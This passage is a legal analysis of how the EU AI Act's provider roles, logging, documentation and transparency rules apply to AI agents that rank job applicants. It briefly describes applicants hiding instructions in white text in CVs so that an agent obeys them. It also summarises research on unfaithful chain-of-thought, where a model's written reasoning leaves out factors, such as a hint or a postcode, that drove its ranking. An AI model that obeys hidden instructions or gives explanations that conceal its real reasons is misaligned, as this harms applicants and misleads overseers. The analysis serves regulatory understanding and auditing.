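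It is less clear how much use makes a company a provider. One request seems a weak basis for imposing all of a provider's duties, although one request can eliminate 190 applicants. The Commission does not suggest a test in the draft. A workable one would be whether the employer has given the agent a role in hiring, for instance by saving a standing instruction, connecting it to the inbox for applications or writing it into the selection procedure.

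The word "classified" is also ambiguous. Suppose the maker of a broadly marketed office agent wrongly believes that the agent is not high-risk. If "classified" refers to the maker's own assessment, an employer that uses the agent for hiring becomes the provider, and the maker benefits from its mistake because Article 25(2) releases it from that role. It makes more sense to read "classified" as referring to the system's legal status, particularly because a system that is already high-risk cannot *become* high-risk.

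### Four routes to the same shortlist

The table shows who would hold which role if an employer obtained the same ranking of 200 applicants in different ways.

| How the employer gets the shortlist | Provider | Deployer | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| It buys a hiring agent | The software firm | The employer | Few, unless the employer rebrands or modifies the agent |
| It tells an office agent to rank CVs, and the maker has set no consistent limits | The office agent's maker | The employer | Whether a court would accept paragraph 12 |
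| It tells an office agent to rank CVs, although the maker has consistently excluded hiring | The employer | The employer | Whether the employer can meet a provider's duties |
| An employee uses the office agent this way against company policy | The maker or, less certainly, the employer | Probably the employer | Whether a forbidden use is under the employer's authority |

Responsibility is clearest when an employer buys an agent designed for hiring. The software firm that designed the agent knows it is the provider and can prepare for the high-risk rules. The employer has the lighter duties of a deployer.

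The employer's role depends on how the maker markets the office agent. If the maker has set no consistent limits, the employer is the deployer of a high-risk system that has probably never had a conformity assessment. If the maker has excluded hiring, the employer is both provider and deployer. The employer may find it hard to tell which applies, since it would have to compare the terms of service with the sales pages, templates and technical documents. It can at least ask the maker to state in writing whether hiring is an intended use.

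The hardest case is an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to rank job applicants against company policy. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. The employee is acting professionally, so the exception does not apply. The employer could argue that it never authorised the use, but it licensed the agent, gave the employee access and will interview the people on the shortlist. The Commission does not let a provider rely on merely stating that a use is excluded when the provider's own conduct contradicts this. By the same reasoning, an employer should probably not be able to rely on a policy that it did nothing to enforce.

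The employer does not necessarily become the *provider*. If the maker has excluded hiring, a single breach by one employee looks more like misuse of the agent than a change to its intended purpose. This is less convincing if managers know about the practice and tolerate it. An employer has much less authority over an agent on an employee's private account, so in that case the employee might be the deployer.

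None of these changes of role has legal effect yet, because Article 25 belongs to Section 3 of Chapter III, which will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027.

Different authorities may supervise the companies involved. Under recital 31 of the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises an AI system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. National authorities still supervise deployers outside that group. If an employer used a model company's own office agent to shortlist job applicants, the AI Office would check the model company and a national authority would check the employer, even if both were examining the same shortlist.

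### What the original provider owes

When someone else becomes the provider under Article 25(1), the original provider stops being the provider of "that specific AI system". The office agent's maker would have no provider duties for the employer's hiring use but would remain the provider of the product it sells to everyone else.

The original provider must still cooperate closely with the new one and supply the information, technical access and other help that the new provider needs to comply. The Omnibus made this duty more concrete. Where relevant, it now includes:

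- technical documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance with a high-risk provider's obligations;
- information about the system's known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

An employer that uses the agent to rank CVs would need all of these. For example, the maker might know that its agent favours the documents it reads first, or that it sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a file. An applicant could exploit the second weakness by adding an instruction in white text to a CV.

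But the original provider owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Because of this exception and paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the duty to cooperate rarely applies to makers of general-purpose agents. A maker that sets no limits is already the provider of a high-risk system, so an employer does not replace it as provider merely by using the agent for hiring. A maker that excludes high-risk uses consistently enough to avoid that status will usually also have met the condition for refusing to cooperate. An employer that ignores the exclusion then becomes the provider and has no right to the maker's help.

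The duty to cooperate would still apply if a company sold an agent only for booking business trips, did not forbid other uses, and a customer turned it into a hiring tool. The company would then have to help that customer. If a system was high-risk from the start, its original provider would also have to cooperate with a new provider that rebranded or substantially modified it.

A good argument for the exception is that the employer had a clear warning and could have bought a hiring agent instead, and that a maker should not have to share its files with everyone who disregards its instructions. In practice the exception is almost a ban, because an employer can hardly complete a conformity assessment without technical documentation or access for testing. This protects applicants well from employers that know the rule, but much less from an employer that does not know it has become a provider.

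The exception is also badly drafted. It says that all of "this paragraph" does not apply, including the sentence that releases the original provider from its role. On a literal reading, an original provider that had excluded high-risk uses would remain a provider alongside the employer. The legislators almost certainly did not intend this, since the rest of the exception concerns only cooperation and documentation.

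### What suppliers of tools and models owe

A provider of a high-risk system usually depends on other companies' products. Article 25(4) requires the provider to make a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process "used or integrated" in the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the list by name. Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

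The software firm would therefore need agreements with the company behind its language model and with other suppliers, such as the services that extract text from CVs and manage calendars. Schnurr proposes that the more an input affects the system's risks, the more information the provider should be able to request about it, and that suppliers should be free to decline requests unconnected to a specific obligation. Under this proposal, the firm could ask the model company how it tested for bias, but would need little from the calendar service beyond information about its known faults.

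Article 53 separately requires model companies to document a model's capabilities and limitations for any company that intends to build it into an AI system, whether or not that system is high-risk. Annex XII sets the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, how the model interacts with outside software, and the type and origin of its training data.

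This duty already applies to models released since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. Companies with older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The software firm can therefore demand the Article 53 documentation well before the written agreements under Article 25(4) become compulsory.

Articles 53 and 25(4) treat open models differently. A company that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters publicly available, does not have to supply the Article 53 documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 25(4) still covers such models, so a firm that downloads one should have a written agreement with the publisher, even though the publisher may not know about the firm.

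An employer that becomes the provider of a repurposed office agent is in a weaker position than the software firm that made the agent, because the employer did not choose the model and may have no contract with the company that trained it. Schnurr contrasts ChatGPT, where OpenAI supplies both the system and the model, with Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's model. Even the software firm may lack full information about the model if, as with Copilot, another company supplies it.

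### What an agent's provider may still lack

Written agreements suit suppliers that a provider selects in advance, but an agent may select other suppliers while running. Schnurr gives the example of search engines, which are among the outside services that agents use most. Search results directly affect what an agent does, but the search company may not know that a high-risk system is using its service. A provider would find it particularly hard to get a written agreement from such a company. The open-source exemption does not help either, since a service that is free to use is rarely under an open-source licence.

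Suppose the recruitment agent looks up an applicant's former employer and finds a report of fraud at another company with the same name. The applicant drops from fourth place to fortieth. The software firm remains responsible for the agent's accuracy, but it has no agreement requiring the search company to explain why it ranked that report first. If the agent were limited to a fixed list of services, the firm would at least know which companies it needs to negotiate with.

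Long supply chains cause a similar problem. A general-purpose product may combine several agents, each with its own model and data sources. If an employer uses it to analyse job applications, Schnurr writes, the provider of the resulting high-risk system may find it impossible to identify every supplier and reach an agreement with each. Schnurr therefore proposes that the provider deal only with its direct suppliers, which would obtain the information they need from their own suppliers.

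Schnurr would also limit the duties in Article 25(4) to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Recital 88 offers some support, because it refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system". Schnurr worries that without this limit, requirements meant for high-risk systems could spread across the whole market for digital services. Suppliers might then refuse to serve high-risk providers at all.

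Passing information along the chain seems sensible, but the limit to direct contracts is harder to accept. Article 25(4) covers anything "used or integrated" in the system, which is broader than the recital, and a recital cannot override an article. The limit would also let suppliers disclose less, while the provider would still have to prove just as much. Large technology companies would benefit as suppliers. Schnurr's paper is part of a series from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. Members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the series support or input, though the views are Schnurr's own.

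Some information will be missing even if every supplier cooperates. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model company cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines its model with particular tools in a particular setting. The company may know how often its model misreads a table, but not what happens when the table contains a nurse's employment history and the next step is an automatic rejection email. The software firm has to find this out by testing the whole agent.

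Suppliers may also withhold sensitive material, such as details of security weaknesses. Schnurr suggests they could show it to an authority or a trusted third party instead. A contract could provide for a trusted third party, but Article 25(4) gives no clear basis for sending the information to an authority instead of the provider, because suppliers owe the duty to the provider.

### Is the Act ready for agents?

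The Commission considers the Act's existing definitions sufficient for agents. The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI governance, agrees that the Act creates duties along the whole value chain. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the organisation's research, Staes-Polet describes roles for model companies, system providers and deployers, and says model companies have a particular responsibility because of their resources and expertise. But The Future Society also concludes, in a passage quoted by Nannini and colleagues, that technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

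Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. In their view, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, what it does there and whose rights it affects, and hardly at all on its internal design.

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) is more critical, arguing that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice. Gardhouse and Oueslati also work at The Future Society, so this is not an independent second opinion. Their longer paper with Kolt traces the problem to three assumptions behind the Act: that a system has clear boundaries when someone starts to use it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company has a clearly defined role.

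These positions are compatible for the hiring agent that an employer buys. The definitions identify the provider, and the software firm can draw up a complete inventory because it decided what the agent would do. Here the critics object to the content of the requirements. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue, for example, that the Act's concept of accuracy assumes a correct answer, which many of the tasks people give agents don't have. There is no single correct order for 200 applicants, but the software firm at least knows that it has to solve this problem.

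Standards would help the software firm most, since they set out how a known provider can comply. It is too early to judge The Future Society's prediction about them, because all but one were still in development in October 2026, according to the European Parliament briefing. Nannini and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They understand the drafts to address agents, each within its own subject, and report that the draft on risk management requires providers to consider a system's level of autonomy.

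The office agent is a harder case because the Commission's definitions identify a provider only with the help of paragraph 12, which is a draft and depends on how the maker markets the agent. This supports the critics' point that roles are unclear, because two employers could use similar agents in exactly the same way and have very different duties.

An inventory by the office agent's maker would not settle the matter either. "Reads files, compares them and writes a summary" describes ranking CVs as well as ranking suppliers' bids. The list of connected systems reveals more. Nannini and colleagues associate recruitment agents with applicant-tracking software such as Workday and Greenhouse, and a maker that offers a ready-made connection to such software can hardly claim that it never had hiring in mind. Placing more responsibility on the model company would help less, because that company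 is furthest from the employer's use of the agent to rank CVs. It could still reduce some risks for everyone, such as by training the model to ignore instructions hidden in documents.

The critics' case is strongest when an employee secretly uses the office agent to rank applicants. The maker has excluded this use, the employer has forbidden it, and the employee probably does not know about Article 25. In Staes-Polet's account, a deployer's part in identifying risks may amount to filling in a form, but nobody would fill one in for a secret, forbidden use. The critics' proposals would not solve this problem. Gardhouse and Oueslati ask for standards that deal explicitly with agents and for AI Office guidance to the providers of the most powerful models, but neither would stop an employee from using the agent this way.

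The employer can also block the agent from the folders and software that hold applications, and check the agent's logs for attempts to open them. This would amount to keeping the kind of inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend to providers. The Act does not clearly require this of an employer that, as far as it knows, has no high-risk system.

### The missing guidelines on Article 25

The European Commission said in December 2025 that it would develop guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). In a footnote to its May 2026 draft on high-risk classification, the Commission wrote that it was still preparing the guidelines, which would explain in more detail when the three situations in Article 25(1) arise. It had apparently not published them by early December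 2026.

The footnote does not mention services that an agent finds while running, so the guidelines may leave that question about Article 25(4) open. Meanwhile, employers are signing office-agent licences that will still be in force in December 2027. An employer that wants to use such an agent for hiring should have the maker agree in the contract that recruitment is an intended use and that the maker takes on the duties of a provider. If the maker refuses, the employer should assume that it would have those duties itself.

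## What must the provider document, record and tell the deployer?

From 2 December 2027, the software firm that sells the recruitment agent must have instructions for use, technical documentation and logs. The instructions are for the employer and cover how to interpret and use the agent's output. The technical documentation shows authorities that the agent meets the high-risk requirements, and the logs record what the agent did while running.

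| Record | Where the rules are | Main readers | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use | Article 13 | The employer | Ten years, as part of the technical documentation |
| Technical documentation | Articles 11 and 18, Annex IV | Market surveillance authorities | Ten years after release |
| Logs | Articles 12 and 19 | The firm and the employer; authorities on request | At least six months |

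These articles do not entitle a rejected applicant to see any of the three, and the right to an explanation comes from another part of the Act. But under Annex VIII in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the firm must submit the instructions for use and a short description of the agent's inputs and operating logic when it registers the agent in the public EU database. An applicant could look there to see what the firm told employers about the agent's weaknesses.

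### Instructions for use

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. How transparent it must be depends on the duties of the provider and deployer under the Act, so the provider does not have to explain what every number inside the language model does. But a recruiter who sees "74" beside a name must be able to find out whether it is a percentage, a rank or a prediction. If the agent's score for the same CV varies by five points between readings, the provider should say so in the instructions. Otherwise recruiters will treat a three-point gap as a real difference between two candidates.

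The instructions must be concise and complete, which is difficult because Article 13(3) requires so much. The right-hand column gives invented entries for the recruitment agent.

| Required information | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Provider's contact details and the intended purpose | Shortlisting for vacancies, not promotion or dismissal |
| Tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may reduce them | Agreement with experienced recruiters' shortlists; lower for scanned CVs |
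| Known or foreseeable risks, including from foreseeable misuse | Applicants can hide instructions in a CV; managers may upload staff appraisals |
| Features that help to explain the output | Recruiters can open the score for each criterion and the CV passage behind it |
| Performance for specific people or groups | Error rates for older applicants and for people with career breaks |
| Input requirements and relevant facts about the data sets | Languages and file types that the firm tested |
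| How to interpret the output | Scores compare applicants for one vacancy only |
| Changes planned at the first conformity assessment | A new version of the language model every six months, after a fixed set of tests |
| Human oversight measures | How to stop a run, reverse a ranking and check rejected applications |
| Computing needs, expected lifetime and maintenance | A monthly update to the calendar connection |
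| How to collect, store and interpret the logs | How to export every entry about one applicant |

Some of these items, including performance for specific groups, are required only "where applicable" or "when appropriate". A provider that left out unfavourable group figures for a hiring agent would find the omission hard to defend, because discrimination is an obvious risk in hiring. Annex IV also requires the technical documentation to give the degrees of accuracy for specific groups. If the provider gave these figures to the authority but not to employers, it would have to explain why employers did not need them.

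The item on explaining outputs has a similar qualification, but the general duty in Article 13(1) still applies, even though a firm could argue that its agent has no explanatory features to describe. A recruiter can hardly interpret a single total without knowing which criteria produced it.

Planned changes matter more for an agent than for most software, because the firm will probably replace the language model several times. A change is not a substantial modification if the firm planned it and assessed it in the first conformity assessment, so the firm benefits from describing its plans precisely. "We may update the agent at any time" would not help, because it describes no particular change.

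### Technical documentation

The provider must write the technical documentation before releasing the agent and keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the agent meets the requirements for high-risk systems and give authorities enough information to check that it does.

Much of Annex IV suits agents well. The provider must describe how the agent interacts with outside software, including other AI systems, and how the agent's own components feed into each other. It must identify the pre-trained models and third-party tools it used and say how it integrated or modified them. It must also state what the system is designed to optimise for, and explain the assumptions and trade-offs behind the main design choices.

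Annex IV does not mention prompts, a developer's written instructions to a language model. The firm should still document them because they are part of the agent's general logic. An instruction such as "prefer candidates with uninterrupted careers" works like a weighting in older software, and it keeps some parents from getting an interview. An authority that saw only a diagram of the components would miss that instruction.

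The documentation must also describe the firm's test procedures, including how it measured potentially discriminatory impacts, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Small and medium-sized companies can provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must create. The Digital Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies.

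All this describes the agent in general. An authority can use it to see how the agent treats career breaks, but not to find out whether it misread a particular applicant's CV.

### What the Act requires of logs

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must make its operation traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. They must cover events relevant to:

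- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or may have undergone a substantial modification;
- the provider's monitoring of the system after release;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use.

The Act does not define an "event". It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people's faces from a distance. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The firm has to decide what to log for the recruitment agent.

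Explaining a decision to an applicant is not one of the listed purposes of logging. But logs should help to identify risks, including those to fundamental rights, and the firm will struggle to detect discrimination if its logs do not link outcomes to their causes.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs the provider controls, and deployers have a matching duty for the logs they control. If the employer uses the agent over the internet, most of the logs will probably be on the software firm's servers, and an authority can demand access to them with a reasoned request. The model company may keep its own logs of the same requests, but neither the firm nor the employer controls those. The firm should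 therefore record every request it sends to the model and every reply.

The retention periods are very different. Nine years after the agent's release, an authority could still read how the firm designed it to treat applicants, but the record of how the agent treated a particular applicant might be kept for only six months.

### What the draft standards add

Two draft standards deal with logging, and neither was final in June 2026. The more technical one, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), comes from a joint project of the European and international standards bodies. The other, prEN 18229-1, is the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and relates logging to the purposes in Article 12. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while the European one adds the link to the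 AI Act that creates a presumption of compliance.

Under the 24970 draft, logs can include inputs, outputs, decisions, errors and notes that people add. A typical entry contains a time, a source, an event type and the data itself. Normal operation (such as a user's request), automated monitoring (such as detection of unwanted bias) or human intervention can trigger logging. Sources include messages between a system and its components and the use of external data, which would cover an agent's tool calls. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, adds that logs should show how the system handled errors, including retries and fallbacks. This is useful for agents, which may carry on after failing to open a file.

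Providers choose which events to log according to risk, but they must explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. A firm that logged only final scores, for example, would have to justify that choice. CEN-CENELEC acknowledges in the introduction to its 18229-1 draft that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, so the draft has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log. The draft also covers storage, privacy and what to include about logging in the technical documentation and instructions for use.

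The May 2026 draft of prEN 18229-1 covers only logging. In February 2026 it still covered transparency and human oversight too, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), and older guides may still describe it that way. Human oversight is now in part 3, which Germany's standards institute, DIN, lists in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Transparency has moved to prEN 18229-2, part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The public summary of that part mentions requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector but gives no details, so for now a firm drafting instructions for use has to rely mainly on Article 13.

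### A log for one rejected applicant

For example, an applicant for a warehouse supervisor job might have four years' experience of leading a team when the employer wants three. The agent ranks this applicant 61st out of 400, shortlists five others and sends a rejection email. An adequate log could contain the following entries, all sharing a reference number so that someone can find them together.

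| Time | Entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The recruiter's instruction and criteria; the firm's standing instructions, version 14 | Whether the employer or the firm set a criterion |
| 09:00 | Language model, version and settings; list of available tools | Which system made the assessment |
| 09:10 | CV and application form retrieved, with file references | Whether the agent used the right documents |
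| 09:10 | CV sent to an outside text-extraction service; 310 words returned from two pages; no error reported | Whether the agent received the whole CV |
| 09:11 | Leadership experience: 18 months; criterion score: 2 out of 10; total: 41 out of 100 | Which finding lowered the score |
| 09:38 | All 400 applicants ranked; this applicant 61st | How the score compared with the others |
| 09:40 | Recruiter opens the shortlist, opens none of the other 395 applications and approves after 90 seconds | What a person actually checked |
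| 09:41 | Rejection email sent, with its full text | What the applicant was told and when |

The fourth entry shows that the extraction service caused the mistake by losing one of the CV's two columns, the one that listed the applicant's job as a supervisor. The language model then assessed an incomplete text, and its estimate of 18 months was reasonable for that text.

A log of final outputs would contain only the score, the rank, the rejection and the email. These entries would be accurate but wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong. The log would look the same if the firm's standing instructions had penalised career breaks, or if the recruiter had typed "nobody over 45". The remedy depends on the cause, since the firm must correct its own instructions and deal with the extraction service, while the employer must answer for what its recruiter typed.

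The fuller log also helps the firm find other people affected by the same fault, whom it could not identify from final outputs alone. The firm could search for CVs from which the service had returned unusually few words per page, then reassess those applicants.

Even this log covers only people who applied. If the agent searches the web for candidates and passes someone over, the only record may be the search query and the list of results. The firm should keep both, because a query such as "recent graduate" could exclude many older candidates before the agent gives anyone a score.

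### Why agents are hard to log

If the agent makes 30 tool calls per applicant, it makes 12,000 for a vacancy with 400 applicants. Some may run at the same time, and a late result may change an earlier score. The log therefore needs reliable timestamps and references that link each result to the step that used it. The 24970 draft requires logging functions to make events traceable to one another where this is relevant, feasible and necessary to manage risk. CEN-CENELEC notes that logging adds cost and can slow a system down.

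When the agent uses an outside text-extraction service, the firm can record only what it sent and what came back. The service may also change without notice, so the same CV could produce different text a month later. When the agent hands a task to another company's agent, the firm may see only the final answer unless the written agreement under Article 25(4) entitles it to more.

An agent with memory can act on information it stored months earlier. It might note in January that an employer rejected two applicants with long commutes, then use that note to rank people in September. By then the firm may have deleted the January log. Six months is only the minimum retention period, so the firm should keep a record of where each stored note came from for at least as long as the agent can use the note, if data protection law allows.

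Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways the provider cannot trace. Smith, a co-author, recommends in a shorter account of the paper that providers version the agent's running state, keep its memory replayable and compare its behaviour with a baseline from the conformity assessment. Smith adds that providers who can neither replay a chain of actions nor detect drift cannot show that their agent is still the system they assessed.

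The paper's conclusion is persuasive for an agent that ranks people, but replaying a run exactly is often unrealistic. A language model may answer the same question differently the second time, and a search engine will not return last year's results. Article 12 requires traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, which need not mean reproducing every step. Saving the original results is usually more useful than being able to run the agent again.

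Detailed logs also create a privacy problem, because they copy CVs, messages and perhaps health information into another database. The 24970 draft allows providers to limit what they log or remove identifying details, and requires them to justify privacy constraints in the technical documentation. But nobody can trace what happened to one applicant from a fully anonymous log. A reasonable compromise would be to replace names with reference numbers, store the key linking them separately and record who uses it. For large or sensitive files, the log could point to the stored original instead of copying it.

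### Can the model's written reasoning serve as a record?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. For the rejected applicant, it might read: "Only 18 months of leadership experience, so I rank this person below the others." A log entry like this is a reliable explanation only if it is *faithful*, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the answer.

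A common test gives the model a hint and checks whether its reasoning mentions it. In the version used by *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a different option, which they choose at random. They assess faithfulness only when the model switches to the professor's option. If the hint changed 30 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledged it in 12 of those cases, a simple score based on such mentions would be 12/30, or 40 per cent. (These figures are invented to show the calculation.)

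In hiring, a recruiter's remark that the director knows one of the applicants might be the equivalent of the professor's opinion. The agent could move that applicant up the list and mention only their experience when explaining the ranking.

Other researchers alter the reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, then check whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer despite a serious inserted mistake, the written steps probably did not determine the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that faithfulness depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured, as well as on the model.

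*Lie to Me* tested QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, and found them substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. But the test used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which appealed to the models' tendency to agree with people. Another study found that some model families' reasoning is much easier to monitor than others', and that reasoning can appear faithful while omitting key factors. For example, an agent might truthfully mention an applicant's short experience but leave out the effect of their postcode.

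*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that the hint test can mislead, because reasoning may be faithful without naming the hint, and a model may mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as concealment, but it does not make the reasoning a dependable record, because it also means that mentioning a factor does not prove the factor mattered.

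The paper's own experiments used three sets of reasoning questions and three models of three to eight billion parameters, which is tiny by late-2026 standards. None of the tests described here had an agent use outside tools to rank hundreds of people. A faithfulness score from these tests would therefore be weak evidence of how often the recruitment agent's explanations are right.

The firm should still save the reasoning because it can contain useful clues, such as the phrase "only 18 months", which would lead an investigator to the missing column in the CV. But the log should label the reasoning as model-written and keep it separate from the tool results and scores. The reasoning is good evidence of a fact when other log entries confirm that fact, but weaker evidence of why the agent preferred one person to another.

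To investigate that preference, the firm can change one detail in an application and rerun the ranking several times, because the results may vary. If removing the postcode consistently moves the applicant from 61st to about 20th, the postcode probably influenced the ranking, even if it never appeared in the reasoning.

The firm should also record whether the text it has saved is the model's internal reasoning or the explanation shown to users. *Lie to Me* cites research by Xiong and colleagues suggesting that the internal reasoning may be more faithful, so the recruiter may be reading the less faithful version. The instructions for use should warn recruiters of this and tell them to check the CV and the separate scores before giving an applicant a reason for the rejection.

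## What must people be told, and what explanation can they demand?

A job applicant will normally see none of the provider's documents or logs, and so depends on other rules. Article 50 of the AI Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with AI. Article 26 requires notices about high-risk systems, and Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of a decision. The GDPR adds older rights, which are more useful for now.

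### Telling people they are dealing with AI

Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems intended to interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not the system is high-risk. Agents already on the market got no extra time to comply.

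The fullest explanation is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, adopted in final form on 20 July 2026. The guidelines describe interaction as a two-way exchange that either side can start, and one message with one reply is enough. A recruitment agent that writes to someone it found online is therefore interacting with that person if they can answer. An out-of-office reply that follows fixed rules does not count, because it does not come from an AI system.

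Article 50(1) also requires the interaction to be direct. It does not apply when a recruiter uses AI to help draft a letter, because the recruiter stands between the system and the applicant. But the Commission exempts AI-written messages only if people have properly reviewed them and sent them as the main correspondents. The mere possibility of human review is not enough. A recruiter who edits a draft, sends it and deals with the reply probably meets that test, but one who approves fifty drafts with one click does not.

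The provider can choose how to inform people. The Commission suggests a label at the top of an agent's email or a spoken statement at the start of a call. It considers some common practices insufficient by themselves:

- a sentence in the terms and conditions;
- a vague word such as "assistant";
- a general notice that a website's services use AI;
- a technical statement such as "this system uses LLMs";
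- a hidden watermark.

The agent must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about it.

Under Article 50(5), the information must be clear, distinguishable and accessible, and people must receive it no later than their first interaction. Each new person needs their own notice. The Commission expects one prominent notice to be enough in most cases, but it also wants one at the start of each interactive session. It is hard to tell when a session starts in a three-week email exchange, so the software firm should label every email. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including insurance, financial advice and health advice. An insurer's agent that asks someone about an illness over several calls should therefore repeat the notice.

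Article 50(1) binds only providers. If the employer changes the agent's display name to "Julia, HR team" and switches off the label, the employer has deceived applicants but has not clearly broken Article 50(1), unless its changes make it a provider. The Commission expects the software firm to keep people informed throughout the agent's life, whoever uses it, so the firm should make the label impossible to switch off.

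### When is it obvious that someone is dealing with AI?

The provider need not inform people if the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission borrows this test from consumer law and sets out two steps for applying it. The provider first works out who is likely to interact with the system, including people outside its target audience. The provider then considers what an average member of that group would notice in the circumstances.

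The Commission wants "almost no doubt left" before a provider relies on this exception. It is not enough that most people know chatbots exist. A provider cannot rely on the exception at all if the members of the public who use the system include children, older people or people with certain disabilities. This rules out the exception for nearly any agent that writes to job applicants, borrowers or patients.

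The recruitment agent must identify itself to applicants but not necessarily to trained recruiters. The Commission's examples of cases where the use of AI is obvious include an internal assistant, including for HR, whose users have proper training and know that they are using AI. Similarly, the exemption covers a diagnostic assistant that only trained doctors use, but not a chatbot that questions their patients.

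### What the guidelines require of agents

According to paragraph 31 of the European Commission's guidelines, AI agents come under Article 50(1) if they can interact with the people instructing them, or with anyone else while carrying out a task. The Commission's examples of tasks include making bookings, managing correspondence, negotiating contracts and buying things.

When an agent contacts a third party, the Commission wants it to disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Article 50(1) mentions only the first disclosure. The Commission justifies the second as a way to make clear who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for its actions. This is sensible, but a court might not read the second duty into the Article. That duty makes little difference to an employer that recruits openly, because the GDPR already requires it to identify itself.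 It could matter to a headhunter whose client wants to stay anonymous, and it is unclear whether naming the headhunter would be enough.

Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will encounter. In those cases, the Commission wants them to build the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to encounter a person, including someone acting for a company. For example, if an agent checks a reference through a former employer's contact form, either a person or a program might read the message, so the agent should disclose that it is an AI.

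An agent should also disclose itself to the user it acts for at key steps, such as authorisation, reporting and validation, including, according to the Commission, when it relies on another AI system's output. A recruiter approving a shortlist might therefore see that the agent compiled it and that an outside skills-testing agent supplied some of the scores. This advice is hard to reconcile with the exception for trained staff. The exception should prevail because it is in the Act, but the notice is still worth giving because a recruiter who knows where a score came from can question it.

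Article 50(1) does not cover agents that deal only with other software, provided nobody intends their output to reach a person. If an applicant's agent arranges an interview time with the employer's agent, neither has to disclose to the other that it is an AI. The duty applies when either agent writes to the recruiter or the applicant. It also covers agents that interact with people through other agents, so the software firm cannot avoid it by giving the writing to a sub-agent. When a person wants proof of an agent's identity, the Commission suggests electronic credentials stored in the EU's digital identity wallets.

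### Marking an agent's emails, calls and reports

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read. They must also make a means of detection available. According to the European Commission, this applies to an agent's output only if people are meant to perceive it, so an agent's intermediate reasoning, web requests and messages to other agents need no marking.

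Only some of the recruitment agent's output needs marking. An email it composes needs marking, but a translation of a recruiter's letter does not. The order of the CVs is exempt because the agent is only arranging existing material, and a score is exempt because it is a short string of numbers. A written summary of an applicant needs marking because the Commission treats summaries as new content. The exemption for some internal business documents does not apply to an assessment of a person, because it covers only strictly technical output.

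Marking a short email is difficult. Text watermarks usually work by slightly changing the model's choice of words, and a three-line message contains few words to change. Information in the email's header is easier to add but disappears when someone copies the text. The Act requires only what is technically feasible. The software firm can use a marking method built into the language model, but it remains responsible for whether the method complies.

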